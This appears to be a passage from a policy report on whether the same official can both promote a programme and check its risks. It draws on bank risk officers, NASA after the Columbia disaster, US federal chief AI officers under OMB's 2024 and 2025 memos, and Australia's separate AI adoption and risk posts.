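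In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied how 372 US banks were governed in 2006, before the crisis, and how they performed from July 2007 to December 2008. They measured performance by the return from holding a bank's shares throughout that period and by the bank's profit relative to its shareholders' capital.

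Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the other banks. Most of the other risk-management arrangements tested, including a dedicated risk committee, made no clear difference. The reporting-line result depends on a minority of the banks. At the time, only 49 of the 372 had a senior risk officer on the executive board, and most had just a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief.

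Reporting to the board seems to have helped, yet banks whose boards had more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked profitable for shareholders. If that is right, the reporting line may have helped because the chief executive could no longer soften a warning before the board heard it, and probably not because directors were naturally cautious.

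Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked more broadly at how strong and independent risk management was at 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from factors such as whether the bank had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

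Their main measure of danger, tail risk, is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Tail risk suits the question better than profit because a trader can earn steady profits for years by taking a small chance of a very large loss.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk the next. Banks with a higher index also earned more on their assets, so strong risk management does not seem to have reduced their profits overall.

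A high index helped a bank's share returns only in a crisis, so a chief executive watching the share price in 2005 would have had little reason to strengthen the risk office. Aebi and colleagues add that a CRO who insists on caution during a boom may leave a bank with lower returns than its rivals, which is hard to explain to shareholders.

### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

Both bank studies have the problem that cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. Owners who dislike risk may want their bank to lend carefully and also have the CRO report to the board. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the CRO never stopped a loan.

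Ellul and Yerramilli looked at banks that were hit hard when Russia defaulted on its debts in 1998. If banks choose their risk controls to match the dangers they face, these banks should have strengthened their controls more than others did. They did not, and their risk management index remained lower from 1999 to 2009. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk, which shapes both their lending and their controls.

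The opposite bias is also possible. If the riskiest banks hire the strongest risk officers, a simple comparison makes those officers look less useful than they are. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses did tend to have a higher index, presumably because they had more risk to manage.

To account for permanent cultural differences between banks, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years. Tail risk was still lower after years in which a bank's index had been higher. That comparison does not rule out changes in a bank's attitude to risk. After a scare, a bank may cut its risky lending and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

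Strong risk management therefore probably reduces large losses, though how much is hard to estimate. The evidence for the reporting line alone is weaker, because it comes from one crisis and a limited number of banks. Both studies also measure the bank's own results, mostly through its share price. A bank can protect its shareholders while passing losses to customers or taxpayers, so lower tail risk is only a rough indicator of public safety.

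### What the Columbia inquiry found

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam insulation fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

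NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. Headquarters gave managers a computer screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle during launch. Managers asked engineers to study the problem but kept launching shuttles in the meantime.

Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, was also due to help manage the next shuttle launch, about a month later. If the foam proved to be a serious danger, NASA's rules required a solution before that launch, and the delay could have pushed back Node 2 as well. Ham was therefore deciding how seriously to take the foam strike while partly responsible for a schedule that a serious finding would have disrupted.

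While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. None of the attempts succeeded, and Ham stopped one request after finding no one who would confirm a firm need for the pictures. The board pointed out that managers were in effect asking the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the engineers would have had to show that it was safe. Without the pictures, they had little chance of proving it was unsafe. The board thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had found the damage early in the flight.

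Ham's two roles gave her a reason to prefer reassurance, but that does not show she acted on it. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and all of them had landed safely. An experienced heat-shield specialist told managers that the strike did not endanger the crew, and a manager with no responsibility for the next launch might have believed him too. The evidence that promotion distorted the decision is weaker here than in the Fermi reactor case, where a commissioner said he did not wait because he wanted to avoid delay.

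The board found that NASA's safety staff, whose job was to question such decisions, attended the meetings but said little. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they had to argue with engineers and managers who almost always knew more. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one safety manager represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once. The board saw this as a conflict of interest with no other check in place.

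An earlier reform was meant to prevent this. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA set one up at headquarters. But the office did not control the safety staff who worked on the shuttle or pay for their work.

Lack of money was also part of the problem. Over about a decade the shuttle programme's budget had lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA had handed much of the daily work to a contractor. Even a fully independent safety office might have missed the danger if it had too few engineers. But the lack of money does not explain why the remaining safety staff depended on the programme they were checking.

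### The technical authority and how NASA changed it

The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, decide which events counted as anomalies, and confirm separately that each shuttle was ready to launch.

It would also have the sole power to grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. Until then the shuttle programme had granted its own waivers. There were more than 3,000 for critical parts, and more than a third of these had gone ten years without a review. Managers who wanted to launch with a known fault would have needed permission from someone who gained nothing from launching on time. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to take direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff, again with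 its own money.

By early 2005 NASA had put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority. He appointed "warrant holders", senior engineers who each had the final say over technical requirements for particular systems. But Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, soon replaced this system with one that relied more on NASA's regional centres. Programme managers would answer to headquarters for cost, schedule and results, while the engineers who checked them would answer to their centre's engineering head and, through the centre's director, to NASA's chief engineer. By 2007 NASA's rules provided for separate lines of technical authority in engineering, safety and health.

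The new arrangement kept the main idea, because a programme manager still could not overrule the checkers or cut their pay. It also kept the checkers close to the work, whereas a small authority at headquarters might have lost touch with it. But the arrangement was less independent than the board had wanted, because the money came through the centres. A centre's director has reason to want its programmes to succeed, since they bring the centre jobs and funding.

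An early test came in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against it because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Griffin decided to launch, arguing that the danger was mainly to the shuttle because the crew could shelter in the space station if the heat shield was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but accepted his reasoning about the crew and did not try to stop the flight. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

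This was better than what happened in 2003, because the objections reached the top and the person who overruled them had to give a reason. The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, since risky flights usually succeed. As administrator, he was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, so the technical authority had moved the conflict between schedule and safety up to him, and he still had to settle it alone.

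One of the organisations the board held up as an example to NASA combined the duties. Naval Reactors, which builds and oversees the reactors in US Navy ships, is responsible for both their performance and their safety, and it had an excellent record. Its director serves for eight years, has deep technical knowledge and does not depend on annual launches to keep public support. Strong expertise and job security may therefore provide some of the protection that separating the duties would, though few organisations can offer either to the same degree.

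### What each kind of separation changes

The DPO rule, the bank reporting line and NASA's technical authority protect a checker from different kinds of pressure.

| | Who can put pressure on the checker | Whether the checker can stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | The employer sets the pay and budget, but may not punish the officer for doing the job | No, the officer advises |
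| Risk officer who reports to the board | The board, more than the chief executive | It varies between banks |
| NASA's authority as the board proposed it | Headquarters, but not the shuttle programme | Yes, by refusing a waiver or not confirming that a shuttle is ready |
| NASA's authority as Griffin changed it | The centre's management | Yes, although the administrator can overrule |

The ban on incompatible jobs is the easiest to enforce, since a regulator can often spot a problem by asking what else the DPO does. It ensures that at least one person does not have to defend the decision under review. In the earlier benefits agency example, it would prevent the official who chose the claims-sorting tool from also reviewing it. But it would not give the reviewer two months to test the tool, or the power to keep it out of use until the test was finished.

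A reporting line helps a warning reach someone who can act on it, but it is of little use if the officer seldom uses it. In the EDPB survey, the most common answer was that DPOs reported to top management only once or twice a year. The line's value also depends on who receives the warning, since a board impatient for growth may ignore a risk officer just as a chief executive would.

A separate budget and a veto offer the most protection, because the checker can investigate without asking the programme for money and can then halt it. They are also the most expensive, since the organisation needs enough experts both to do the work and to check it. A checker with a veto and no responsibility for the schedule may also be too cautious. Allowing appeals to the head of the organisation reduces that risk, but then someone with both duties makes the final decision.

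Small organisations may lack the resources to comply with even the ban. According to ECIJA, the Spanish regulator has accepted that one person can be both DPO and head of information security in a small body with few resources, provided that it takes steps to limit the conflict. Organisations can also share a DPO. In the typical country in the EDPB survey, about a third of DPOs worked for more than one organisation, although several regulators worried that some had too many clients to serve any of them properly. Van Asbroeck and colleagues suggest a cheaper safeguard, in which DPOs step aside when a question concerns their own department. Someone else who understands the work and doesn't have the same conflict then has to review that department. Larger bodies can appoint two people, as Australia does by giving AI adoption and AI risk to separate officials.

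## Chief AI officers in US federal agencies

Each US federal agency must have a chief AI officer who both promotes the agency's use of AI and manages the risks of that use. The officer can refuse to let a pilot skip the usual safeguards and can reimpose them on a tool that someone else has exempted, whereas a European data protection officer can only advise.

In 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since defined the job in two memos. The first was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. In April 2025, President Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both memos cover AI that agencies use themselves, except in national security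 systems, and both require extra safeguards for the riskiest uses. The 2025 memo calls these high-impact AI, meaning uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

### The two memos compared

The combined mandate predates the Trump administration's 2025 memo. The 2024 memo listed 21 duties for the officer: ten on coordination, four on promoting AI and seven on managing its risks. One of the promotion duties was to advocate AI's benefits within the agency and to the public. The 2025 memo cut the list to ten duties, with promoting adoption first, and put most of the risk work into a single item about high-impact AI.

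| Subject | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The officer finds good uses for AI, removes barriers and advocates its benefits | The officer promotes "responsible AI innovation and adoption" across the agency |
| Compliance | The officer runs a risk programme, assesses risks where necessary and sets up controls against non-compliant AI | The officer oversees compliance and sets up processes for high-impact AI |
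| Exempting a use that OMB lists as risky | Only the officer can do this, and must report it to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official can do it after notifying the officer, who can overrule; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Independent review | The officer, an oversight board or a testing office reviews the system | The officer sets up the process, and someone who did not help develop the system reviews it |
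| Pilots | Exempt only for evaluating a product before purchase or for controlled testing | Exempt if they are limited in scale and length and the officer certifies them |
| Tracking | The officer keeps the inventory of AI uses and a central record of exemptions and waivers | Much the same, plus a record of certified pilots |
| Waivers | The officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same test |

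Under the 2024 memo, the chief AI officer, who had a duty to advocate for AI, could also carry out the independent review of a risky system, as long as the officer had no direct part in developing it. The 2025 memo requires a reviewer who did not work on the system, but that reviewer no longer has to check that the benefits outweigh the risks. The reviewer instead lists concerns and gaps for whoever decides whether to accept the risk. The memo does not let the reviewer stop the system, and it does not prevent the reviewer from working for the chief AI officer.

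The change to exemptions also has mixed effects. It takes this power away from the chief AI officer, the agency's main promoter of AI, but may give it to a programme manager who wants the tool even more. The officer can overrule the manager only by making the rules stricter, which is a sensible safeguard if the officer uses it.

The rules on waivers hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 memos. Both memos state the test in the same words, and the 2024 memo already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. However, *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the 2025 test as more permissive, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) treats the public disclosure of waivers as new.

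OMB also dropped several safeguards in 2025. Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, offer a way to opt out where practicable, or check whether a system works worse for some demographic groups. They must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer appeals where appropriate. The cuts would reduce an agency's required safety work even if separate officials handled promotion and safety, so any decline in safety after April 2025 would be hard to attribute to combining the two duties in one officer.

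### From overseers to advocates

*Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the White House fact sheet accompanying the 2025 memo, said chief AI officers would now be "change agents and AI advocates" and would stop overseeing "layers of bureaucracy". In the announcement of the policy (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes.

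The fact sheet suggests a way to separate the duties, with officers promoting lower-risk AI and limiting the risks of higher-impact AI. But the memo doesn't restrict promotion to low-risk tools. Someone also has to classify each tool, and an official who wants quick adoption has a reason to call it low-risk.

The new description may matter more than the new list of duties, because officers can infer from it what their superiors want. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance". They expect agencies to value officers who get systems running, and lawyers and reviewers to lose influence over the speed of deployment. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the reward for adoption has gone up while good review is as hard to measure as before. The argument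 is plausible, but it rests on policy documents, spending and officials' backgrounds. Appraisals or promotions would be better evidence of what agencies reward.

### One tool from proposal to deployment

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example has to follow the 2025 memo before it can use its claims-sorting tool.

| Step | What the chief AI officer does | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|
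| Proposal | Promotes AI and advises on the money it needs | The agency head and finance chief, who receive the advice |
| Classification | Can overrule a colleague who says the tool is not high-impact | OMB, on request, and the public, through a published summary |
| Pilot | Certifies that it can go ahead without the full safeguards | The public, if the pilot appears in the inventory |
| Independent review | Sets up the process | A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the tool |
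| Accepting the risk | May sign, or leave it to another official | Whoever signs, after seeing the reviewer's comments |
| Waiver | Grants it and recertifies it every year | OMB, which must receive a report within 30 days, and the public, through a published summary |
| Daily use | Oversees compliance and keeps the inventory | OMB and the public, through the yearly inventory, and claimants, through appeals |

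The 2025 memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets important government benefits. Under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so it would not be enough by itself for the claims team to argue that the tool only puts claims in order and that staff still decide each one. But if an official determines that the tool is not high-impact and the chief AI officer lets that determination stand, none of the compulsory safeguards apply.

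The officer could also certify a pilot. The memo requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration but doesn't set a maximum number of claimants or months. A six-week pilot in one small office is a sensible way to find faults before they affect many people, but a year-long pilot across a whole region looks much more like ordinary use.

To use the tool fully, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. The independent reviewer comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The memo tells agency heads to let trained officials accept the risk at the "lowest appropriate level", so the agency head may never hear about the tool. This speeds up decisions, but someone close to the project may sign.

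The two-month test could still delay the tool until next year. The officer can waive the test only if testing would raise overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A large backlog of unpaid claims might justify a waiver, but missing a target of twenty tools would not. The officer must consult other officials, make the decision personally, and give written reasons based on a risk assessment. The agency must tell OMB about the waiver but does not need its approval.

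Each large agency also has an AI governance board. The agency's deputy head or an equivalent official chairs it, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board includes officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, law and budgets, who may notice problems the chief AI officer has missed. But the memo does not require the board to approve individual tools, pilots or waivers.

Some agencies have added their own checks. According to Langevin, the General Services Administration sends waiver requests to its governance board as well as to its chief AI officer. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

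OMB gave chief AI officers, who are responsible for AI adoption, the power to waive AI safeguards. Investigators of the Columbia disaster, by contrast, wanted NASA's waivers to come from someone with no responsibility for the launch schedule. Some commenters on the draft of OMB's 2024 memo objected that the officers would have too much discretion. OMB's reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), shows that they suggested time limits, periodic reviews, publication or a complete ban on waivers. OMB added annual certification and public summaries but let the officers keep the waiver power. It also declined to commit to tying agencies' budgets to their compliance.

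### Who holds the post

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for the chief AI officers of 266 federal agencies. By October 2024, 80 agencies had publicly named one, including the 24 largest. Of these 80 officers, 71 (89%) were dual-hatted, meaning they also held another post, most often chief information officer, the official in charge of an agency's computer systems.

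All the officers, including the nine without a second post, had to both promote AI and manage its risks, so the 89% figure does not measure the combined mandate. A second post takes up time and can add another conflict. For example, a chief information officer who is also chief AI officer may have to judge tools that their own department bought or built. That would probably be disqualifying under the rule that the EU's Court of Justice applied to data protection officers.

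Officers told Wang and colleagues that agencies combined the posts because deadlines were tight, money was short, and existing officials already knew the agency's systems. Some thought a small agency had too little AI work for a full-time officer. Officers in larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post, because the amount of AI work was growing and they also faced questions from Congress and the press.

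About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request funds for AI in their 2025 budgets. The others, excluding the Defense Department, asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer's staff and operations, which might pay for one or two people. An official with so small a staff would struggle to test many tools carefully, even without a duty to promote them.

Some commenters on the draft 2024 memo wanted agencies to stop dual-hatting once they could set up proper AI offices. OMB replied that its rules had to suit agencies of very different sizes. The 2024 memo did require officers at large agencies to treat AI as a primary role, separate from data or computing in general. The description of the officer's duties in OMB's signed 2025 memo omits that requirement and lets small agencies appoint a slightly more junior official.

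Denford and colleagues compared 17 Biden-era and nine Trump-era members of the council that coordinates chief AI officers. They found that 89% of the Trump-era members had come from a government job, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. They interpret the difference as a shift from officials who generate ideas to officials who put systems into use.

The comparison is weak evidence for that shift. Denford and colleagues classified the Biden-era members by the job they held before joining and the Trump-era members by their current job, which could explain part of the gap. The groups also include people who were not chief AI officers, such as the secretaries of state Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio. The Trump-era group has only nine people, so classifying one person differently would change the result by 11 percentage points.

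### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, checked their inventories and found that not all were ready (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard section for 90 high-impact uses; retired or moved back to development four others |
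| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
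| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs withdrew four tools, and Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. A missing inventory does not prove that an agency lacks the safeguards, but the public could not check what Homeland Security was doing with Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

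Reclassification is harder to judge. The two uses the Energy Department reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. General office assistants are seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so the change may have been correct. But it also exempted both products from the safeguards just as the safeguards became compulsory. The change alone does not show whether the officer was correcting a mistake or trying to keep the tools.

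The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has also taken a narrow view of what counts as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the office said AI that helps evaluate job applicants would probably not need the extra safeguards. Under the 2025 memo, agencies should presume that pre-employment screening is high-impact. The two positions are compatible if the AI's output plays only a minor part in the hiring decision, which depends on how staff use it.

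The inventories also show little about how well agencies did the work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* includes nine questions about the safeguards for each deployed high-impact use, and agencies answer eight of them by choosing from a list. An agency could report that it had tested a tool whether the testing lasted two months or an afternoon. Veterans Affairs provided a complete record for 90 uses, but its answers don't show how careful its reviews were.

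### Few waivers and one very broad waiver power

FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention any waivers. If officers were using waivers to get around the rules, many should have appeared by the deadline. One of the few came from the Energy Department, whose chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it did not have to provide a review.

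The small number of waivers is only mildly reassuring, because an agency rarely needs one if it can reclassify a tool or run it as a pilot, and it may not publish its waivers or inventory on time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies develop their procedures.

The Department of Homeland Security went much further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's emotions or future behaviour. OMB's memo allows waivers only for its own safeguards, so this power covers rules the department set for itself.

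Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely, without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought a capable officer could easily write a justification that met this condition. FedScoop did not report that the officer had used the power.

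The directive is the clearest example of how the combined mandate could weaken AI safeguards. It gives the power to waive the department's AI bans to the official whose job includes promoting AI. The department could have kept some flexibility by giving that power to its head instead, or by requiring the privacy office to agree to waivers. The directive also reduced the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them.

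### Audits, money and staff

Agencies followed AI rules poorly before OMB defined the officer's duties, so the officer's combined mandate cannot have caused those early failures. In 2023, GAO auditors found that OMB and the personnel office had not completed key tasks required by a 2020 law. Langevin cites a study from around the same time in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that federal AI rules required.

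Some kinds of compliance improved after agencies appointed the officers. Wang and colleagues found that only 12% of agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order called for, whereas 86% of large agencies published a plan or statement under the 2024 memo. GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the AI management and staffing tasks it checked, which were due by March 2024. Having one clearly responsible official may have helped, but the White House was also paying much closer attention.

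These checks measured whether officials had finished required tasks, not whether an officer's interest in adoption had affected a decision about a particular tool. An inspector general, an agency's independent auditor, could examine that by comparing the reviewer's comments with what the agency did next. Both OMB memos leave inspectors general with their existing powers, but neither requires them to check waivers or pilots.

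Staff shortages are a strong rival explanation for weak safeguards. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human involved in AI decisions (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Human oversight is a compulsory safeguard for high-impact AI. Appointing a separate safety official would not supply the missing staff, and might take up a senior post that the department could otherwise use for them.

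The shortage predates those cuts. In 2024 the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded", according to Wang and colleagues. Agencies now have more AI to check. Denford and colleagues counted 961 federal AI contracts in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026.

### Would anyone listen to a safety-only officer?

The main argument for combining the two duties is that agency leaders would ignore an AI officer who had no part in adoption. Such an officer might hear about a tool only after the contract was signed, and colleagues would have little reason to ask for advice that could only slow them down. An officer who helps teams get tools approved learns about projects early and can offer that help in return for cooperation.

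There is some support for combining promotion and safety duties in one official. Denford and colleagues suggest that the focus on adoption may raise a chief AI officer's standing and bring the post closer to the officials who run an agency's main services. One officer told Wang and colleagues that organisations may resist creating a separate senior AI post, and that an existing official can draw on established relationships. NASA's safety staff had little influence during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight.

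But this defence shows that a safety official needs status, information and early involvement, which an agency can provide without also making that official promote AI. OMB could require teams to tell a risk official about every new tool before signing a contract, and could give that official a seat on the governance board and a separate budget. In the study of US banks, chief risk officers who reported to the board seem to have been effective without any duty to increase lending. An officer who gains influence by getting systems running could also lose it by delaying a popular one.

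A second defence is that promoters of AI need the public to trust it. Langevin argues that people will not accept AI in areas such as health care and benefits unless they believe the government manages it responsibly. A far-sighted advocate would therefore want careful testing, much as an agency that promotes flying wants to prevent crashes. The incentive is probably weaker for AI, because a wrongly rejected benefits claim attracts far less attention than a plane crash and the claimant may never learn that AI was involved. It became weaker still when OMB stopped requiring agencies to tell people when AI played a part in decisions against them.

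None of this research isolates the effect of giving one official both promotion and safety duties. Wang and colleagues studied who held the post and whether agencies met their obligations, while Denford and colleagues studied policies and backgrounds. Neither group compared similar AI tools overseen by officials with and without a promotion duty. Such a comparison would be difficult within the federal government because OMB gave both duties to every agency's chief AI officer at the same time. Comparing results before and after April 2025 would not isolate the effect either, because the officers had both duties throughout.

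Researchers could compare agencies that differ in, for example, whether a board must also approve waivers or whether the independent reviewer reports to the chief AI officer. They would need to know how many faults each reviewer found, how often the agency fixed them before using the tool, and how many turned up later. They could also compare the US with Australia, which gives AI adoption and AI risk to separate officials.

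## Australia's separate officials for AI adoption and AI risk

Australian government agencies have to fill two AI posts. An accountable official handles risk and a chief AI officer promotes adoption, whereas in US federal agencies one officer does both. The Australian government prefers agencies to appoint a different person to each post but doesn't require it, and some agencies have given both posts to one person.

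### The two posts

Australia created the risk post first, through a government policy on responsible AI use that took effect in September 2024 and gave agencies three months to name an accountable official. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2024) made this official responsible for carrying out the policy, telling the DTA about any new high-risk use of AI, and taking part in government-wide AI forums. An agency could split the job between several people or give it to the chair of a committee.

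None of these duties included the power to delay or refuse a tool. The policy also did not make the official responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI, though an agency could add that responsibility. An official with only the minimum duties therefore had less than a full safety duty.

A second version of the policy, which the Australian National Audit Office summarises in a 2026 audit, added checks on individual tools in December 2025. If the benefits agency with the claims-sorting tool were Australian, the policy would cover the tool because it could materially influence decisions about claimants. The agency would have to name an owner for the tool, start an impact assessment while designing it, and apply any agreed safeguards before using it. If the assessment rated the tool's inherent risk as high, the agency would have to report it to the accountable official and have a board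 or senior executive govern it. That board or executive could insist on the two-month test, but the accountable official could do so only if the agency had granted that power.

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start these assessments for new tools, and until 30 April 2027 to apply the rules to existing ones. The DTA is also setting up a committee to give non-binding advice on high-risk uses across government, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing.

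The adoption post dates from November 2025, when the government told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026. Information Age (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, later told the Senate that leadership on AI had been "patchy". Agencies give the post to an existing senior executive, who need not be a technical expert and apparently gets no extra pay. Any incentive to favour adoption therefore has to come from the officer's appraisal, career prospects or view of the job.

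### Finance's advice on filling them

The Department of Finance, which leads the government's push for AI adoption, described how the posts should fit together in *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies.

| | Accountable official | Chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Carrying out the policy on responsible AI use | Driving adoption |
| Focus | Governance and risk | Opportunity and transformation |
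| Who can hold it | One or more officials, or the chair of a body | One senior executive |

Finance compares the chief AI officer to an accelerator and the accountable official to a brake. The chief AI officer pushes for adoption within risk limits that the accountable official sets. The pack also makes the accountable official responsible for high-risk uses, which goes further than the DTA's 2024 rules. An agency that read both documents could reasonably be unsure whether its accountable official should stop a bad project or just report it.

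Finance wants different people in the two posts "where possible", but lets agencies combine them, for example if they are small. Its main worry is that an accountable official who also became chief AI officer might concentrate on compliance and stifle innovation, whereas the usual worry about combining such duties is that safety will suffer. Either could happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the duty that suffers is whichever one superiors reward less. An official who has answered for compliance since 2024 may well keep giving it priority. But the government is now pressing agencies to adopt AI, so the official could easily come to favour adoption instead.

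According to the pack, leaders with both posts will have to manage the tensions of being "both advocate and guardian". Finance recommends that their agencies make "explicitly clear" how they will do this. The advice is sensible but thin, because in the pack Finance does not suggest a specific method, such as having someone else approve the tools the officer has championed. It also does not ask agencies to publish their plans or send them to anyone, so an agency could ignore the advice without anybody noticing.

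Alex Roberts, of the Department of Finance's AI unit, wrote that every choice of chief AI officer involves trade-offs and that the guidance was meant to help agencies choose deliberately. Many agencies were slow to appoint an officer. By 22 May 2026, only 37 of the 104 agencies then required to appoint one had told the department they had done so. Including bodies for which the post was optional, the number reporting an appointment rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 on 29 June.

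Information Age found that 104 of the 106 agencies required to appoint an officer had done so by 1 July. The two exceptions were a new environmental regulator, created that day, and the Inspector-General of Taxation, which GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* now lists as having an officer. An agency could meet the requirement with either one official or two.

### The arrangements agencies chose

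In December 2025 the technology news site iTnews asked 30 agencies about their plans, and 14 disclosed them (*Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*, 2025). Seven had given, or planned to give, the adoption post to an existing executive, three wanted a standalone officer, and four had not decided. The federal police and the securities regulator, ASIC, were each appointing one executive to both the adoption and risk posts. ASIC's executive already led its work on data analytics and AI.

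At the foreign ministry, the chief information officer was the accountable official, and the chief AI officer was a more junior executive who reported to him. The official promoting AI therefore reported to the one responsible for its risks, the reverse of the arrangement in which a risk official depends on a promoter for appraisals and money. This should favor caution over adoption, because the chief AI officer is supposed to challenge the accountable official's assumptions and may hesitate to challenge a boss. But the chief information officer may also have to judge tools from his own department, and the only other AI officer works for him.

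Some agencies separated the posts by moving the official who held the risk post into the adoption post. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* shows that its head of technology moved from accountable official, the risk post, to chief AI officer, and that its head of data governance took over the risk post. The agriculture department, DAFF, moved its chief digital and data officer in the same way and gave the risk post to its chief information and security officer. A former risk official should know the rules well and may therefore promote AI more carefully. However, the new risk official inherits tools that a colleague has already overseen and may now want to expand.

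At Safe Work Australia, the chief information officer holds the risk post and the chief operating officer holds the adoption post. The privacy regulator wrote the division into its *Instrument of Appointment Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, in which its head, Tydd, made a general manager accountable for driving adoption and listed no risk duties.

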